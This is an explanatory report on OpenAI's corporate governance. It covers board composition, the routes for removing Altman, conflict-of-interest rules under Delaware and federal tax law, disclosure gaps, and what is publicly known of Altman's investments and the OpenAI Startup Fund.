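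The attorneys general limited Altman's influence on the Group's board in two ways. As an employee, he cannot count toward the independent majority that the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires. With nine directors, the Group needs five independent ones, so it would still comply if three of the eight non-executives had disqualifying ties, such as customer relationships. The Group must also have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, all made up only of independent directors, which keeps Altman off them. The memorandum requires no such committees at the Foundation, whose board has the final say over who sits on either board.

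Christiano's appointment gave the Delaware Department of Justice the second Foundation-only director it had required, about a month before the deadline. It is less clear whether the appointment also satisfied California. The California memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano qualifies if "current" means anyone who is a director when the year ends, but not if it means someone who was a director when the parties signed in October 2025. In its own account of the plan, OpenAI wrote that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on that board, which sounds more like moving an existing member than adding a new one.

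The practical difference is small. If an existing director had left the Group's board instead, eight of ten Foundation directors would have sat on both boards, compared with nine of eleven now. But that director would have brought direct experience of how the Group's board works, while Christiano brings technical knowledge of AI safety that bankers and lawyers lack.

The nine directors who sit on both boards have to keep track of which one they are acting for. Outside lawyers and the Group's chief compliance officer, who works for the company the Foundation is supposed to control, give them required annual training on this. Not For Private Gain questions whether even conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles apart. It also warns that if most of the directors were mainly loyal to the company, the Foundation's special shares would mostly protect those directors from large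 stockholders such as Microsoft. In that case, the arrangement might make Altman's job safer, because investors who lost confidence in him would have little power to act.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a blunter critic, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided some evidence in his 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the Safety and Security Committee, which Altman had left in September 2024, had twice formally requested delays to models. He added that its questions had slowed other releases, and he reported no pushback. His testimony shows that a Foundation committee can delay the company's products, but it is much weaker evidence that the full board would overrule Altman on a commercial contract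 or dismiss him.

### Who can remove Altman

Altman holds three positions, and who can remove him depends on the position. The vote counts below assume that all directors take part and that he votes to keep his place. The 2016 bylaws do not bar a director from voting on his own removal.

| Position | Who can remove him | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Director of the Foundation | The Foundation's directors | 6 of 11 |
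| Director of OpenAI Group | The Foundation's directors | 6 of 11 |
| Director of OpenAI Group | The Group's stockholders | Two-thirds of the vote |
| Chief executive of OpenAI Group | The Group's directors | 5 of 9 |

Altman's right to notice of meetings gives him little protection against removal from the Foundation's board. Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority of the directors, acting as members, can remove another director by signing a written consent, without a meeting or advance notice. Six signatures would be enough if that rule is still in force.

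The Foundation cannot dismiss Altman as chief executive directly, but it can change the board that has that power. Suppose Kolter, Christiano and four directors who sit on both boards want him out, while the other four support him. The six have a majority at the Foundation and can remove him from both boards. On OpenAI Group's board, though, Kolter and Christiano have no vote, and the remaining eight directors are split four to four, which is not enough to dismiss him. The Foundation can then give his seat to someone who agrees with the six, making the vote five to four for dismissal. The Foundation could therefore use its power over appointments to force his dismissal, provided that at least four of the directors on both boards were willing to do so.

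Neither attorney general can dismiss Altman, but they can go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties. According to Not For Private Gain, such neglect could include failing to remove a Group director who undermines the mission. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint the Group's directors, but not before replacing one of them.

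A stock market listing could change these calculations. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers of appointment and removal after a listing. Under the California memorandum, only the Foundation's board, on which Altman has a vote, can decide to give up the shares that carry those powers.

In 2023 the directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman but no way to keep the company running without him. That may have changed a little, because by August 2026, according to Parekh, Brockman was running OpenAI's day-to-day operations while Altman remained chief executive. If the board dismissed Altman now, an experienced manager would already be in charge of daily business, unless Brockman resigned too, as he did in 2023.

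## How conflicts of interest are handled under policy and law

OpenAI's directors can protect it from a chief executive's conflict of interest only if they learn of the conflict and then decide without him. The conflict policy that the board said it was strengthening in March 2024 presumably sets out how they do this, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it. In its early tax returns, OpenAI stated that any member of the public could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict policy. When the magazine Wired asked for them in December 2023, OpenAI replied that its practice had changed and supplied only a limited financial statement.

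The nonprofit's 2016 bylaws and the memorandum with California both mention a conflict policy, but neither explains who must disclose what or when directors must recuse themselves.

The Internal Revenue Service publishes a sample conflict-of-interest policy in its instructions for charities seeking tax exemption. The sample is the best guide to what such policies usually contain. Charities do not have to adopt it, but many do with few changes. OpenAI's policy may be stricter or looser.

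### Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law

Boards have a legal incentive to handle conflicts carefully even without a detailed policy. Section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects a deal between a corporation and one of its insiders if the deal meets any one of three conditions:

- Directors without a stake approved it in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing the material facts.
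- Stockholders without a stake approved it in an informed vote, free of coercion.
- The deal was fair to the corporation and its stockholders.

Until 2025 this protection was fairly weak. The conflict alone did not void a deal that met one of the conditions, but a court could still review the deal's fairness and order the insider to pay damages. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature amended the section through Senate Bill 21. If a deal qualifies under the amended section, the conflict is no longer grounds for a court to block it or award damages against directors and officers. *Corporate boards' loss of faith in Delaware's elusive new 'good faith' contrivance* (Tian and Sonnenfeld, 2026) presents the bill as an attempt to stop companies from leaving Delaware after its Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, repeatedly ruled against boards.

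Directors who skip the disclosure and the vote do not violate Section 144, but they lose the easiest way to qualify for its protection. They and the insider may then have to prove in court that the deal was fair, which is slow and expensive.

The section covers officers as well as directors, so it would have applied to a contract between OpenAI and a company Altman partly owned even between November 2023 and March 2024, when he was chief executive but not on the board.

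The 2025 protection also applies to the OpenAI Foundation, although the Foundation has no stockholders. Section 114 of the same law applies most of Delaware's corporate rules to corporations without stock, but it excludes charities from the option of a stockholder vote. That option would add nothing at the Foundation anyway, because the directors are its only voting members. An insider deal there therefore needs either approval by directors with no stake in it or a fair price and process. It is less certain whether the protection would also block a lawsuit by an attorney general on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries, since legislators wrote the amendments with stockholder lawsuits in mind.

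### One contract from disclosure to monitoring

In a hypothetical case, a charity needs electricity for a data center, and its chief executive, who is also a director, owns 60 percent of a power company that offers to supply the electricity for $100 million. The table compares what is publicly known about OpenAI's rules for such a conflict with standard practice.

| Step | Publicly known about OpenAI | Standard practice |
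|---|---|---|
| Annual disclosure | No rule published | Directors and officers list outside interests on a questionnaire |
| Disclosure of the deal | Directors must know the facts for their approval to count (2016 bylaws) | The insider reports his stake when talks begin |
| Materiality | No test published | The other directors decide whether a conflict exists |
| Recusal | No rule published; a director with a conflict counts toward a quorum (2016 bylaws) | The insider answers questions, then leaves for the discussion and vote |
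| Market comparison | No rule published | A person or committee without a stake looks for alternatives |
| Vote | Directors without a stake approve, unless the deal is fair anyway (2016 bylaws) | A majority of directors without a stake approves |
| Minutes | No rule published for conflicts | The minutes record the interest, the alternatives, the vote and who was present |
| Monitoring | No rule published | The board reviews the arrangement periodically |

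Annual disclosure is meant to give the board a list of companies to watch for. Under the IRS sample policy, insiders sign a yearly statement that they have read the policy and agree to follow it, but they do not have to list their holdings. Many charities use a fuller questionnaire, but a list from January will not include a company in which the chief executive invests in March. It may also omit stakes he holds through a fund or a family trust, unless the policy covers indirect interests, as the IRS sample does. Directors may also see a power company on the list without realizing that it will later want to sell the charity electricity.

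He therefore has to disclose his interest again when the deal comes up, and saying that he owns shares is not enough. In a case the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2006, the restaurant company Benihana had sold stock to a firm partly owned by one of Benihana's directors. The other directors knew about his position at the firm, but nobody had formally told them that he had negotiated on its behalf. The court still upheld the sale, finding that they had been sufficiently informed. The amended section 144 expressly includes an insider's part in starting or negotiating the deal among the facts that directors must know.

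Some deals never reach the directors. The contract may be too small to need board approval, or the charity may rent computing from a cloud company that buys electricity from the chief executive's business. A policy that covers only direct dealings would miss the conflict in the second case, because the charity has no contract with his company.

Once the directors know about an interest, they have to decide whether it is material. Section 144 defines a director's material interest as a benefit, not shared with stockholders generally, that could reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. The percentage owned is a poor guide to this. If the power company is worth $1 billion, the chief executive's 60 percent is worth $600 million, but so is 3 percent of a company worth $20 billion. The value of the contract can also mislead, because a start-up that signs a famous customer can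 often raise money at a higher valuation. If the power company's valuation rose by a fifth, the chief executive's stake would gain $120 million, which is more than the charity is paying for the electricity. The directors can make this calculation only if they know what he owns and what the company is worth, and he is usually the main source for both.

Recusal then keeps him out of the decision. Under the IRS sample policy, he may make a presentation, but he leaves before the directors discuss the contract and vote. He may still influence the outcome, because the charity's staff, who work for him, will have chosen a site, estimated its power demand and drawn up a shortlist of suppliers long before the meeting. He may also know the highest price the charity would accept, which is valuable to a company negotiating with it. A stricter policy would bar him from these earlier stages and have the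 negotiators report to an independent director for this one deal.

In the third quarter of 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to apply section 144's protection at the pleading stage because a board had allegedly failed to wall off a conflicted chief executive from the sale of the company, according to Morrison Foerster's *Sec Lit IQ* (2026), a law firm newsletter. Courts generally assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the board did anything wrong. But it does mean that a vote by directors with no stake in the deal may not end a lawsuit early if the chief executive was free to shape the deal beforehand.

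To judge the price, the directors need evidence from someone other than the seller. One example is the insurer Fidelity National Financial's grant of stock to its chairman, William Foley, to keep him in his post. A special committee hired a pay consultant, asked for legal advice and negotiated Foley's request down from $60 million to $50 million. *Delaware court splits Foley pay fight at Fidelity National Financial* (Bongat, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a stockholder's claim over the grant but let another proceed over the pay the directors had set for themselves. The stockholder alleged that this pay was 67 percent above the median at comparable companies in 2024.

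The price of ordinary grid electricity is easier to compare than executive pay, because the charity can get quotes from other suppliers. If the chief executive's company plans to build a new kind of reactor, there may be no comparable supplier, and any estimate of a fair price will depend heavily on when the reactor works and what it costs to run. A consultant's review can also be too narrow if it considers only whether the price is reasonable for that much power in that place, and not whether the charity would have chosen another site, or a smaller one, if its chief executive hadn't owned a power company.

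Section 144 can require more votes than the bylaws do. To qualify for the section's protection, a decision needs a majority of all the disinterested directors in office, including those who miss the meeting. Four votes may be enough for an ordinary decision of the Foundation's board when attendance is low, but a contract with Altman's company would need six votes from the other ten directors to qualify, assuming all ten were disinterested. A board can reduce the number by giving the decision to a committee, such as one with three members, where two votes are enough.

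A majority can still approve a bad deal out of loyalty or fear of conflict with the chief executive. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked a plan by the internet company Cloudflare to preserve its two founders' voting control, even though a special committee had handled it. The court found a reasonable chance that stockholders could prove the committee had acted to appease the founders rather than in the company's interests, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*.

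Tian and Sonnenfeld object that after this ruling no board can know what will count as good faith, however careful its process. They disclose that Cloudflare's committee hired them to present their research on founder-controlled companies, though they say they gave no opinion on the plan. Their complaint is fair, since section 144 was supposed to make outcomes more predictable. But if following the required steps always proved good faith, a board determined to please its chief executive could protect almost any contract with him by hiring a consultant and holding a vote. The good-faith condition is therefore worth some uncertainty, particularly at OpenAI, where staff once forced the return of a chief executive the directors had dismissed.

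Minutes matter mainly as a record for people who later review how a board handled a conflict. Under the IRS sample policy, they should name the person with the interest, describe it, list the people present for the discussion and vote, and summarize the alternatives. Minutes that say only that the directors approved a contract "after discussion" don't show whether the chief executive had left the room. Since the 2025 amendments, a Delaware stockholder with a proper purpose can generally inspect only documents on a fixed list, which includes board minutes and the questionnaires on which directors and officers disclose their ties. Emails are not normally on the list, so the minutes may be the stockholder's only account of the meeting.

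A conflict of interest lasts as long as the contract does. If a charity buys power from a company that its chief executive partly owns, and the company delivers eight months late, the employee who decides whether to demand compensation may report to the chief executive. The same problem arises when the contract is renewed, expanded or raised in price, which staff may treat as routine. The chief executive may also increase their stake in the supplier after the board has approved the deal. A board can address these risks by approving the contract up to a fixed amount, requiring a new vote for any amendment, and asking an internal auditor to compare the payments with the terms. No public information shows whether OpenAI does any of this.

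### Federal tax law and the price of the contract

Delaware law mostly concerns how directors reached a decision. Federal tax law also covers the price, and bars a charity's insiders from receiving more from it than they give in return. The IRS could once enforce this only by revoking the charity's tax exemption, which punished the charity for having lost money. In 1996 Congress added section 4958 to the Internal Revenue Code to tax the insider who received the excess.

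The section applies to "disqualified persons," meaning people who were in a position to exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the five years before the deal. The category includes chief executives, voting directors, and companies in which such people hold more than 35 percent of the voting power. In the invented example, both the chief executive and his power company are disqualified persons.

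If the electricity was worth only $80 million, the charity's $100 million payment included an excess benefit of $20 million. All the taxes in the table are percentages of that excess, not of the full price.

| Item | Calculation | Who pays whom | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess benefit | $100 million − $80 million | | $20 million |
| Correction | Excess, plus interest | Insider to charity | $20 million, plus interest |
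| Initial tax | 25% of the excess | Insider to US Treasury | $5 million |
| Tax on managers who knowingly approved the deal | 10% of the excess, capped at $20,000 per deal | Managers to US Treasury | $20,000 in total |
| Additional tax if the insider does not correct the deal in time | 200% of the excess | Insider to US Treasury | $40 million |

If the power company returns the excess promptly, it pays $25 million plus interest. Only $5 million of that is a penalty, because the other $20 million belonged to the charity. The IRS can waive the penalty if the company had reasonable cause and did not willfully neglect the rules. If nobody corrects the deal in time, the company and its owner owe $45 million in taxes and still owe the charity $20 million. The total is $65 million before interest, more than three times what they gained.

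The large additional tax gives an insider a strong reason to repay the money after the IRS has found the excess, but it does much less to discourage the deal in the first place. An insider who expects to repay when caught gains $20 million if the IRS never notices and loses $5 million if it does. Leaving interest aside, the insider comes out ahead on average unless the IRS catches more than 80 percent of these deals, and it examines well under 1 percent of charities' returns each year. The risk of a damaged reputation or a lawsuit by an attorney general may deter insiders more than the tax does.

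Directors who approve the deal risk even less. They would owe 10 percent of the excess, or $2 million, but the cap reduces this to $20,000, which they share. They owe it only if they knew that the deal gave the insider an excess benefit and approved it willfully and without reasonable cause. They normally owe nothing if they relied on a reasoned written opinion from a qualified professional.

The charity can also shift the burden of proof to the IRS, which will presume that a price is reasonable if people without a conflict approved it in advance, relied on suitable data about comparable deals, and documented their reasons at the time. The written record must be ready by the next meeting or within 60 days of the decision, whichever is later. If the directors in the example had three independent quotes of around $100 million, the IRS would need good evidence that $80 million was the right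 figure. The IRS could easily rebut the presumption if the directors' own file contained an offer of $80 million for the same power.

OpenAI's directors have a practical reason to follow the steps of a conflict policy, because the same independent vote, price comparison and minutes can help them under both Delaware and tax law. The tax presumption is stricter in requiring data on comparable deals, which section 144 does not mention as a condition for approval by directors.

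A smaller stake makes the tax case much harder. If the chief executive owned 30 percent of the power company, his shares would not make the company a disqualified person. His share of the $20 million excess would be $6 million, and the IRS would have to show that he received this benefit indirectly through the company. Delaware's Section 144 sets no ownership threshold, so a 30 percent stake in a major supplier could easily be a material interest.

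Different rules apply to private foundations, which usually get their money from a single family or company. Section 4941 forbids most deals between a private foundation and its insiders, even at a fair price. The insider in the example would owe 10 percent of the whole $100 million, or $10 million, for each year until the parties corrected the deal. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation has filed its returns as a public charity, the kind of organization section 4958 covers. It would have trouble operating as a private foundation, because private foundations generally cannot own more than 20 percent of a business's voting stock.

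### What a charity must report

Public charities answer questions about their governance on Form 990, an annual return that anyone can read. A charity must state whether it has a written conflict policy, whether directors, officers and key employees have to disclose their interests every year, and whether it regularly monitors and enforces the policy and, if so, how. It must also explain whether and how it makes the policy available to the public. Federal law does not require a charity to have such a policy, so it can truthfully answer no to all of these questions. A yes is only modest evidence that it handles conflicts well, because the charity does not have to attach the policy or show that it worked in any particular case.

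The charity gives more detail on Schedule L, an attachment to the form. It must list business deals with insiders, their relatives and companies in which they hold more than 35 percent, generally once payments in a year pass $100,000. For each deal, it must name the other party, explain the relationship and give the amount. Excess benefit transactions of any size go in a separate part of the schedule. The $100 million power contract would be listed as a business deal, with the name of the chief executive's company, but would normally be left out if he held only 30 percent of that company.

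The information also arrives late. A charity that uses the calendar year has until the following May to file its return and can extend the deadline to November. If it signed the contract in January 2025, the public might not learn of it from the return until November 2026, twenty-two months later.

### When OpenAI Group signs the contract

These rules apply most clearly to contracts that a charity signs itself. At OpenAI, however, OpenAI Group buys the chips and electricity, and the Foundation holds only a minority of its shares.

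Section 144 still applies to OpenAI Group, which is a Delaware stock corporation. Its duty to pursue a public benefit does not exempt it from the ordinary rules on insider deals or deprive its directors of the protection those rules provide. Law360's *Del. Chancery Axes Student Loan Co. 'Unfair' Lender Deal Suit* describes a ruling on MPower Financing, a student lender that, like OpenAI Group, is a public benefit corporation. A stockholder sued to block MPower's plan to borrow from its largest lenders and shareholders on terms that would give two hedge funds control. The court dismissed the suit because the statute protected the deal.

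More people can challenge a bad contract at the Group than at the Foundation. The Group's stockholders can sue on its behalf, although they usually must first show that at least half of its board could not have fairly judged whether the company itself should sue. The Foundation is one of those stockholders and could sue over an overpriced deal or replace the directors who approved it, but most of its own directors also sit on the Group's board and may have approved the deal themselves.

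A stock market listing would strengthen those directors' position. Section 144 presumes that directors of listed companies are disinterested if the board has found them independent under the stock exchange's rules and they are not parties to the deal. In the Fidelity National Financial case, which Bongat calls the first to interpret this presumption, the stockholder pointed out that three directors sat on the boards of Foley's other companies and had invested with him in sports teams, including the Vegas Golden Knights. The court held that these ties were not enough to overcome the presumption. OpenAI Group's directors lack this presumption while the company remains private, so a stockholder who showed that some of them had invested alongside Altman would have a somewhat better chance.

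It is much less clear whether the tax on excess benefits applies to benefits provided by the Group. Altman is a disqualified person in relation to the Foundation because he is a voting member of its board. Under the tax regulations, a charity can also provide an excess benefit indirectly, through a company it controls. For a stock corporation, control means owning more than half of the stock by vote or value.

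The Foundation falls well short of the test's threshold by value, since it held 26 percent when the recapitalization closed. The IRS has a reasonable argument that the Foundation qualifies by vote, because its Class N shares let it appoint the Group's directors, and tax law often measures voting power by the ability to elect a board. But other stockholders can vote on other matters and have some say in removing directors. No public ruling appears to settle how the test applies to shares like these.

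Suppose OpenAI Group paid $20 million too much to a company its chief executive controlled. If the Foundation controls the Group for tax purposes, the IRS could treat the overpayment as the Foundation's own and impose the same $5 million initial tax. If it doesn't, section 4958 would probably not apply, even though the Foundation would bear $5.2 million of the loss through its 26 percent stake. Microsoft, the employees and the other investors would bear the remaining $14.8 million.

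Form 990 has a similar gap. Schedule L covers the Foundation's own dealings, and OpenAI Group is a separate taxpayer, so the Group's supply contracts are unlikely to appear there. Even if the Foundation accurately reported no insider deals, its return would reveal almost nothing about the business.

Securities law would fill much of this gap if OpenAI Group listed its shares. A company preparing to go public must disclose deals above $120,000 from roughly its last three financial years in which a director or executive has a material interest. It must name the person and give the approximate value of the interest. An exception applies when the person's only link to the other company is a board seat, a holding of less than 10 percent, or both. The company must also describe its policy for reviewing and approving such deals, including who applies it and what standards they use. For OpenAI, that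 description would probably be the first detailed public account of its conflict policy.

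## What is publicly known of Altman's investments

Unlike members of Congress, who file yearly accounts of their assets, Altman is not legally required to publish a list of what he owns. Outsiders have to piece his holdings together from tax returns, securities filings, testimony and journalism. Most official records describe a company or a fund and mention Altman only if he crosses a reporting threshold, so they are a poor guide to his whole portfolio.

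Altman's investment portfolio is unusually broad. From 2014 to 2019 he ran Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies. He also invests in his own name and through funds such as Hydrazine Capital, which he co-founded in 2012.

### OpenAI's tax returns

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (Form 990) for 2024 covers the year of the governance reforms. Altman signed it under penalty of perjury on 17 November 2025 as director, president and chief executive, so he was apparently still an executive of the Foundation three weeks after the recapitalization.

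OpenAI's nonprofit answered no to every question about dealings with insiders, reporting no excess benefits, no loans or grants to insiders, and no reportable business with directors, their relatives or companies in which they held more than 35 percent. These answers reveal very little about Altman's investments, because the nonprofit itself bought almost nothing, and other OpenAI entities bought the computing power. The nonprofit spent $7.8 million in 2024, of which $7.6 million went out as grants and about $165,000 went mostly to accounting fees and depreciation.

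Some of those entities were partnerships for tax purposes. Under the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, a charity reports a partnership's activities as its own, in proportion to its interest. The nonprofit could therefore have had to report some of the business's contracts on its return. But OpenAI stated that the nonprofit received no share of the partnerships' income or loss that year, so its share of any contract may have been close to zero.

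The form has other limits even for deals that a charity signs itself. IRS instructions add insiders' stakes together, so a supplier would count if Altman owned 20 percent of it and another director owned 16 percent. However, the charity only has to make a reasonable effort to find out, such as sending insiders a yearly questionnaire. In one of the IRS's examples, a charity may rely on a donor's written answer about a relationship whether or not the answer is true. If an insider left a company off the questionnaire, the charity could omit a deal with that company and still comply. It can also leave out ordinary purchases from listed companies on the terms they offer everyone.

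ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a database page built from the nonprofit's tax returns for 2016 to 2024, flags insider transactions only for 2016 and 2017, when the nonprofit still ran the research and paid the researchers. The lack of reported deals since 2019 may be due more to the business moving into other entities than to any change in insiders' behavior.

The returns give more detail on the conflict policy. For both 2021 and 2023, OpenAI reported that it monitored and enforced the policy by having its secretary remind directors and officers of it every year and take their questions. For 2024, it described a stricter process in which directors and officers must disclose potential conflicts and, each year, confirm that they comply with the policy and complete a conflicts disclosure form. The board's Audit Committee, made up only of independent directors, oversees this process.

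This is the best public evidence of what the board meant in March 2024 by "strengthening" the policy. The change may be smaller than it looks, since OpenAI had already reported for 2023 that insiders had to disclose their interests annually. But unlike a reminder, a signed form sent to a committee leaves a record. OpenAI has not published the form, so it is unclear whether Altman must list small stakes, shares held through funds, or his family's investments. On access to its policies, OpenAI wrote that it made no documents public "except as required by law".

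### Filings by listed companies and investment funds

Securities law produces better information, but only about some kinds of holding.

| Filing | Who files it | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering document or proxy statement | A company that is going public or already listed | Shares held by its directors, top executives and anyone with more than 5 percent | Smaller outside investors |
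| Schedule 13D | An investor who passes 5 percent of a listed company and may seek influence | The size and purpose of the stake | Private companies and smaller stakes |
| Section 16 reports | Directors, officers and holders of more than 10 percent of a listed company | Purchases and sales | Trades by other shareholders |
| Form D | A private company or fund raising money under a common exemption | The amount raised and the names of executives and directors | The investors |
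| Form ADV | An investment adviser | The adviser's owners, its private funds and their gross assets | The companies those funds own |

An investor now has five business days to file a first Schedule 13D, down from ten days, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A company or fund must file Form D within 15 days of its first sale. It must also state how much of the proceeds it will pay to the insiders named on the form, according to the National Law Review. But if Altman only invests in a start-up, its Form D will not mention him.

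The thresholds are percentages, so large stakes can go unreported. Altman could own 4 percent of a listed company worth $20 billion, a stake of $800 million, without appearing in its filings, provided he was neither a director nor an officer. He would have to report a $12 million stake if it were 6 percent of a listed company worth $200 million. The discussion site Reddit disclosed the size of his holding, about 9 percent including affiliated funds, in February 2024 because it was going public and he held more than 5 percent. He had left its board two years earlier, so the documents would not have had to name him if he had owned half as much.

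### Testimony and court exhibits

Altman's best-known sworn statement about his finances came in May 2023, when Senator John Kennedy asked him at a hearing whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. Nobody followed up by asking about his stakes in other companies, including any that filings do not cover.

Parties to a lawsuit can demand documents from each other and question witnesses. Musk had a motive to do both, because his complaint accused Altman of self-dealing, including through OpenAI's business with companies in which Altman had invested. A complaint is only an accusation, however, and Musk's main case was that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Parties have to produce what is relevant to the claims, not a full inventory of a defendant's wealth, and courts often let them keep financial details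 under seal. An exhibit can therefore be excellent evidence of one stake on one date without showing the rest of the portfolio or what Altman has bought since.

### Estimates of the whole portfolio

The most ambitious count of Altman's investments appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 3 June 2024. Reporters Berber Jin, Tom Dotan and Keach Hagey counted stakes in more than 400 companies, held directly or through investment funds, and valued the holdings he controlled at no less than $2.8 billion as of early that year. They also reported that he had borrowed from JPMorgan Chase to invest more.

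Other estimates from the same months were lower. Bloomberg put Altman's fortune at about $2 billion in March 2024, and Forbes put it at about $1 billion in April. By late 2025 the Forbes figure had risen to around $2 billion. None of these estimates included a significant stake in OpenAI.

Part of the gap comes from measuring different things. The value of the holdings a person controls can include other investors' money in his funds, while his net worth should exclude that money and subtract his debts. Most of the rest comes from uncertainty about prices. A private company's share price is visible only when the company raises money, which may happen once in two years, and the latest buyers often get better terms than earlier shareholders have. If one energy start-up made up a third of the portfolio at its latest price but was worth only half that price, the total would be a fifth too high.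 The Journal's figure is best read as a rough indication of scale.

The number of companies Altman has invested in matters more for judging conflicts of interest than the value of his holdings. The average holding would be worth about $7 million, but a few large ones probably account for most of the total, and even a small stake can matter if the company depends on an OpenAI contract. OpenAI's purchasing staff cannot be expected to recognize all 400 companies by name, so they would need an up-to-date list to check suppliers against.

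Taylor, replying for OpenAI's board, told the Journal that Altman had followed the company's policies and been transparent about his investments, and that OpenAI was managing potential conflicts carefully. The 2024 tax return lends this some support, since its description of the policy shows that a disclosure procedure existed. But Taylor was vouching for what Altman had told the directors. Without the disclosure forms or the Audit Committee's minutes, an outsider cannot check whether the list the directors received matched the one the reporters compiled.

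### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which OpenAI announced in May 2021 as a $100 million fund for young AI companies. Those companies would also get early access to OpenAI's technology. The fund later grew to $175 million. The money came from Microsoft and other outside investors, and OpenAI contributed none.

A venture fund normally has limited partners, who supply most of the money, and a general partner, who chooses the investments and controls the fund. A company that sets up such a fund usually owns the general partner. In February 2024, Axios reported that Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name because it wanted to start quickly and this was the easiest way given the company's structure. It said it had always meant the arrangement, by then nearly three years old, to be temporary.

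A securities filing dated 29 March 2024, three weeks after Altman rejoined the board, showed that he had given up control of the OpenAI Startup Fund to Ian Hathaway, a partner who had worked on the fund since 2021. OpenAI said that Altman had never personally invested in the fund or had a financial interest in it. The transfer left control with an individual rather than with OpenAI's board.

Two months later, Toner said in her podcast interview that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Hagey, who wrote a biography of Altman, gave more detail in the Journal in March 2025. She reported that a director heard about the fund's unusual structure at a dinner party in the summer of 2023, and that the board spent months trying to find out more. Executives first told the directors that the structure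 was for tax reasons and later that it had simply been faster.

In response to Toner's interview, Taylor said he was disappointed that she was revisiting the events and pointed to WilmerHale's review. The review's published summary does not mention the fund, so it neither confirms nor contradicts her account. OpenAI has not disputed that Altman was the legal owner. The open questions are what he told the directors and whether he stood to gain.

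The public has only OpenAI's word on the second question, because the fund's partnership agreement is private. General partners commonly keep about 20 percent of a fund's profits. The fund reported gross assets of about $325 million, which was about $150 million more than its investors had committed. If that difference had all been profit, a general partner's usual share would have been about $30 million. Giving up such a share would be unusual for a venture investor, but it would make sense if Altman was only holding the fund on OpenAI's behalf.

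The directors had good reason to want to know about Altman's role in the fund even if he earned nothing from it. Whoever controlled the fund could decide which start-ups received money and early access to OpenAI's models, and Altman was investing in start-ups himself. The directors could not have learned of his role from the nonprofit's tax return, because OpenAI did not include the fund among its related organizations for 2023. That omission is consistent with the fund legally belonging to someone else. Such separate ownership also makes it doubtful that a director's right to inspect the nonprofit's records would have extended to the fund's.

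### Altman's equity in OpenAI

OpenAI has long said that Altman holds no direct equity in the company. According to an earlier version of its structure page, his only interest was through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small investment before he joined full-time. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that he still had a tiny sliver of equity through that fund, and that he had sold the equity he once held through a fund run by the venture firm Sequoia.

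Altman's 2023 answer to the Senate was thus right about direct ownership but left out his indirect interest. Many people would consider a passive interest in a fund too remote to mention, but even a tiny share of OpenAI could be worth a lot of money. The value of the Foundation's stake at the recapitalization implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company, so a 0.01% share would be worth $50 million. Neither Altman nor OpenAI appears to have published the size of his interest.

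Altman's salary is small for a chief executive. In 2024 he received $65,638 from OpenAI's related entities, plus $48,036 in other compensation, and his reported pay has never been much higher, according to ProPublica. In its tax return for that year, OpenAI reported that three of the twelve directors and officers in its pay table took part in an equity plan through profits interests, which give the holder a share of any growth in a company's value after the grant. The form calls for names and amounts, but OpenAI gave neither, so the return alone does not prove that Altman had no equity. If OpenAI's other statements are accurate, he was not one of the three.

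In May 2024, Altman said on the podcast *All-In* that OpenAI had needed a majority of directors without a financial interest, and that he had taken no equity so that he would count as one of them. He also said that if he could start again he would take some, because people found it suspicious that he had none. That September, news agencies reported that the board was considering giving him a stake, and Bloomberg mentioned 7 percent, then worth more than $10 billion. Altman told employees that there was no plan to give him a giant stake. Taylor said the directors had discussed equity but no specific figures. When the recapitalization closed in October 2025, OpenAI said that Altman had received no equity, and it does not appear to have announced a grant since.

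Altman owns almost none of OpenAI, which removes one conflict of interest, because a chief executive with billions of dollars in OpenAI shares would have a strong reason to put profit ahead of the mission. People often cite this as evidence that he has no conflicts, but it does nothing about those created by his outside investments and may make them slightly worse. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $20 million and he owned 30 percent of that supplier, he would gain $6 million and bear almost none of OpenAI's loss. Equity would be a weak remedy, since with 1 percent of OpenAI he would lose only $200,000 in the same deal. Independent approval of the contract would protect OpenAI far better.

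### What a public offering would reveal

OpenAI had not yet listed its shares when two bank chief executives joined its board in July 2026, and Dina suggested that a listing might follow in 2027. Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, a company can submit a draft registration statement for private review if it agrees to publish that draft and any earlier ones at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the same condition in the SEC's more recent version of the procedure. The public might therefore see OpenAI's account of its deals with Altman's companies only about two weeks before those presentations begin.

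Item 404, the rule on related-party transactions (eCFR, *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*), covers both completed and currently proposed deals above $120,000. SEC (2007) guidance confirms that it applies to first offerings. The rule also covers indirect interests, which might include any stake Altman holds in a business that sells electricity to OpenAI's cloud supplier.

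The exception for board seats and stakes below 10 percent is the largest gap. The examples below are invented and assume a contract worth more than $120,000.

| Altman's link to the supplier | Value of his stake | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 percent of a $50 million company | $6 million | No |
| 9 percent of a $20 billion company, and a board seat | $1.8 billion | Yes |
| 9 percent of a $20 billion company, where he is also an executive | $1.8 billion | No |
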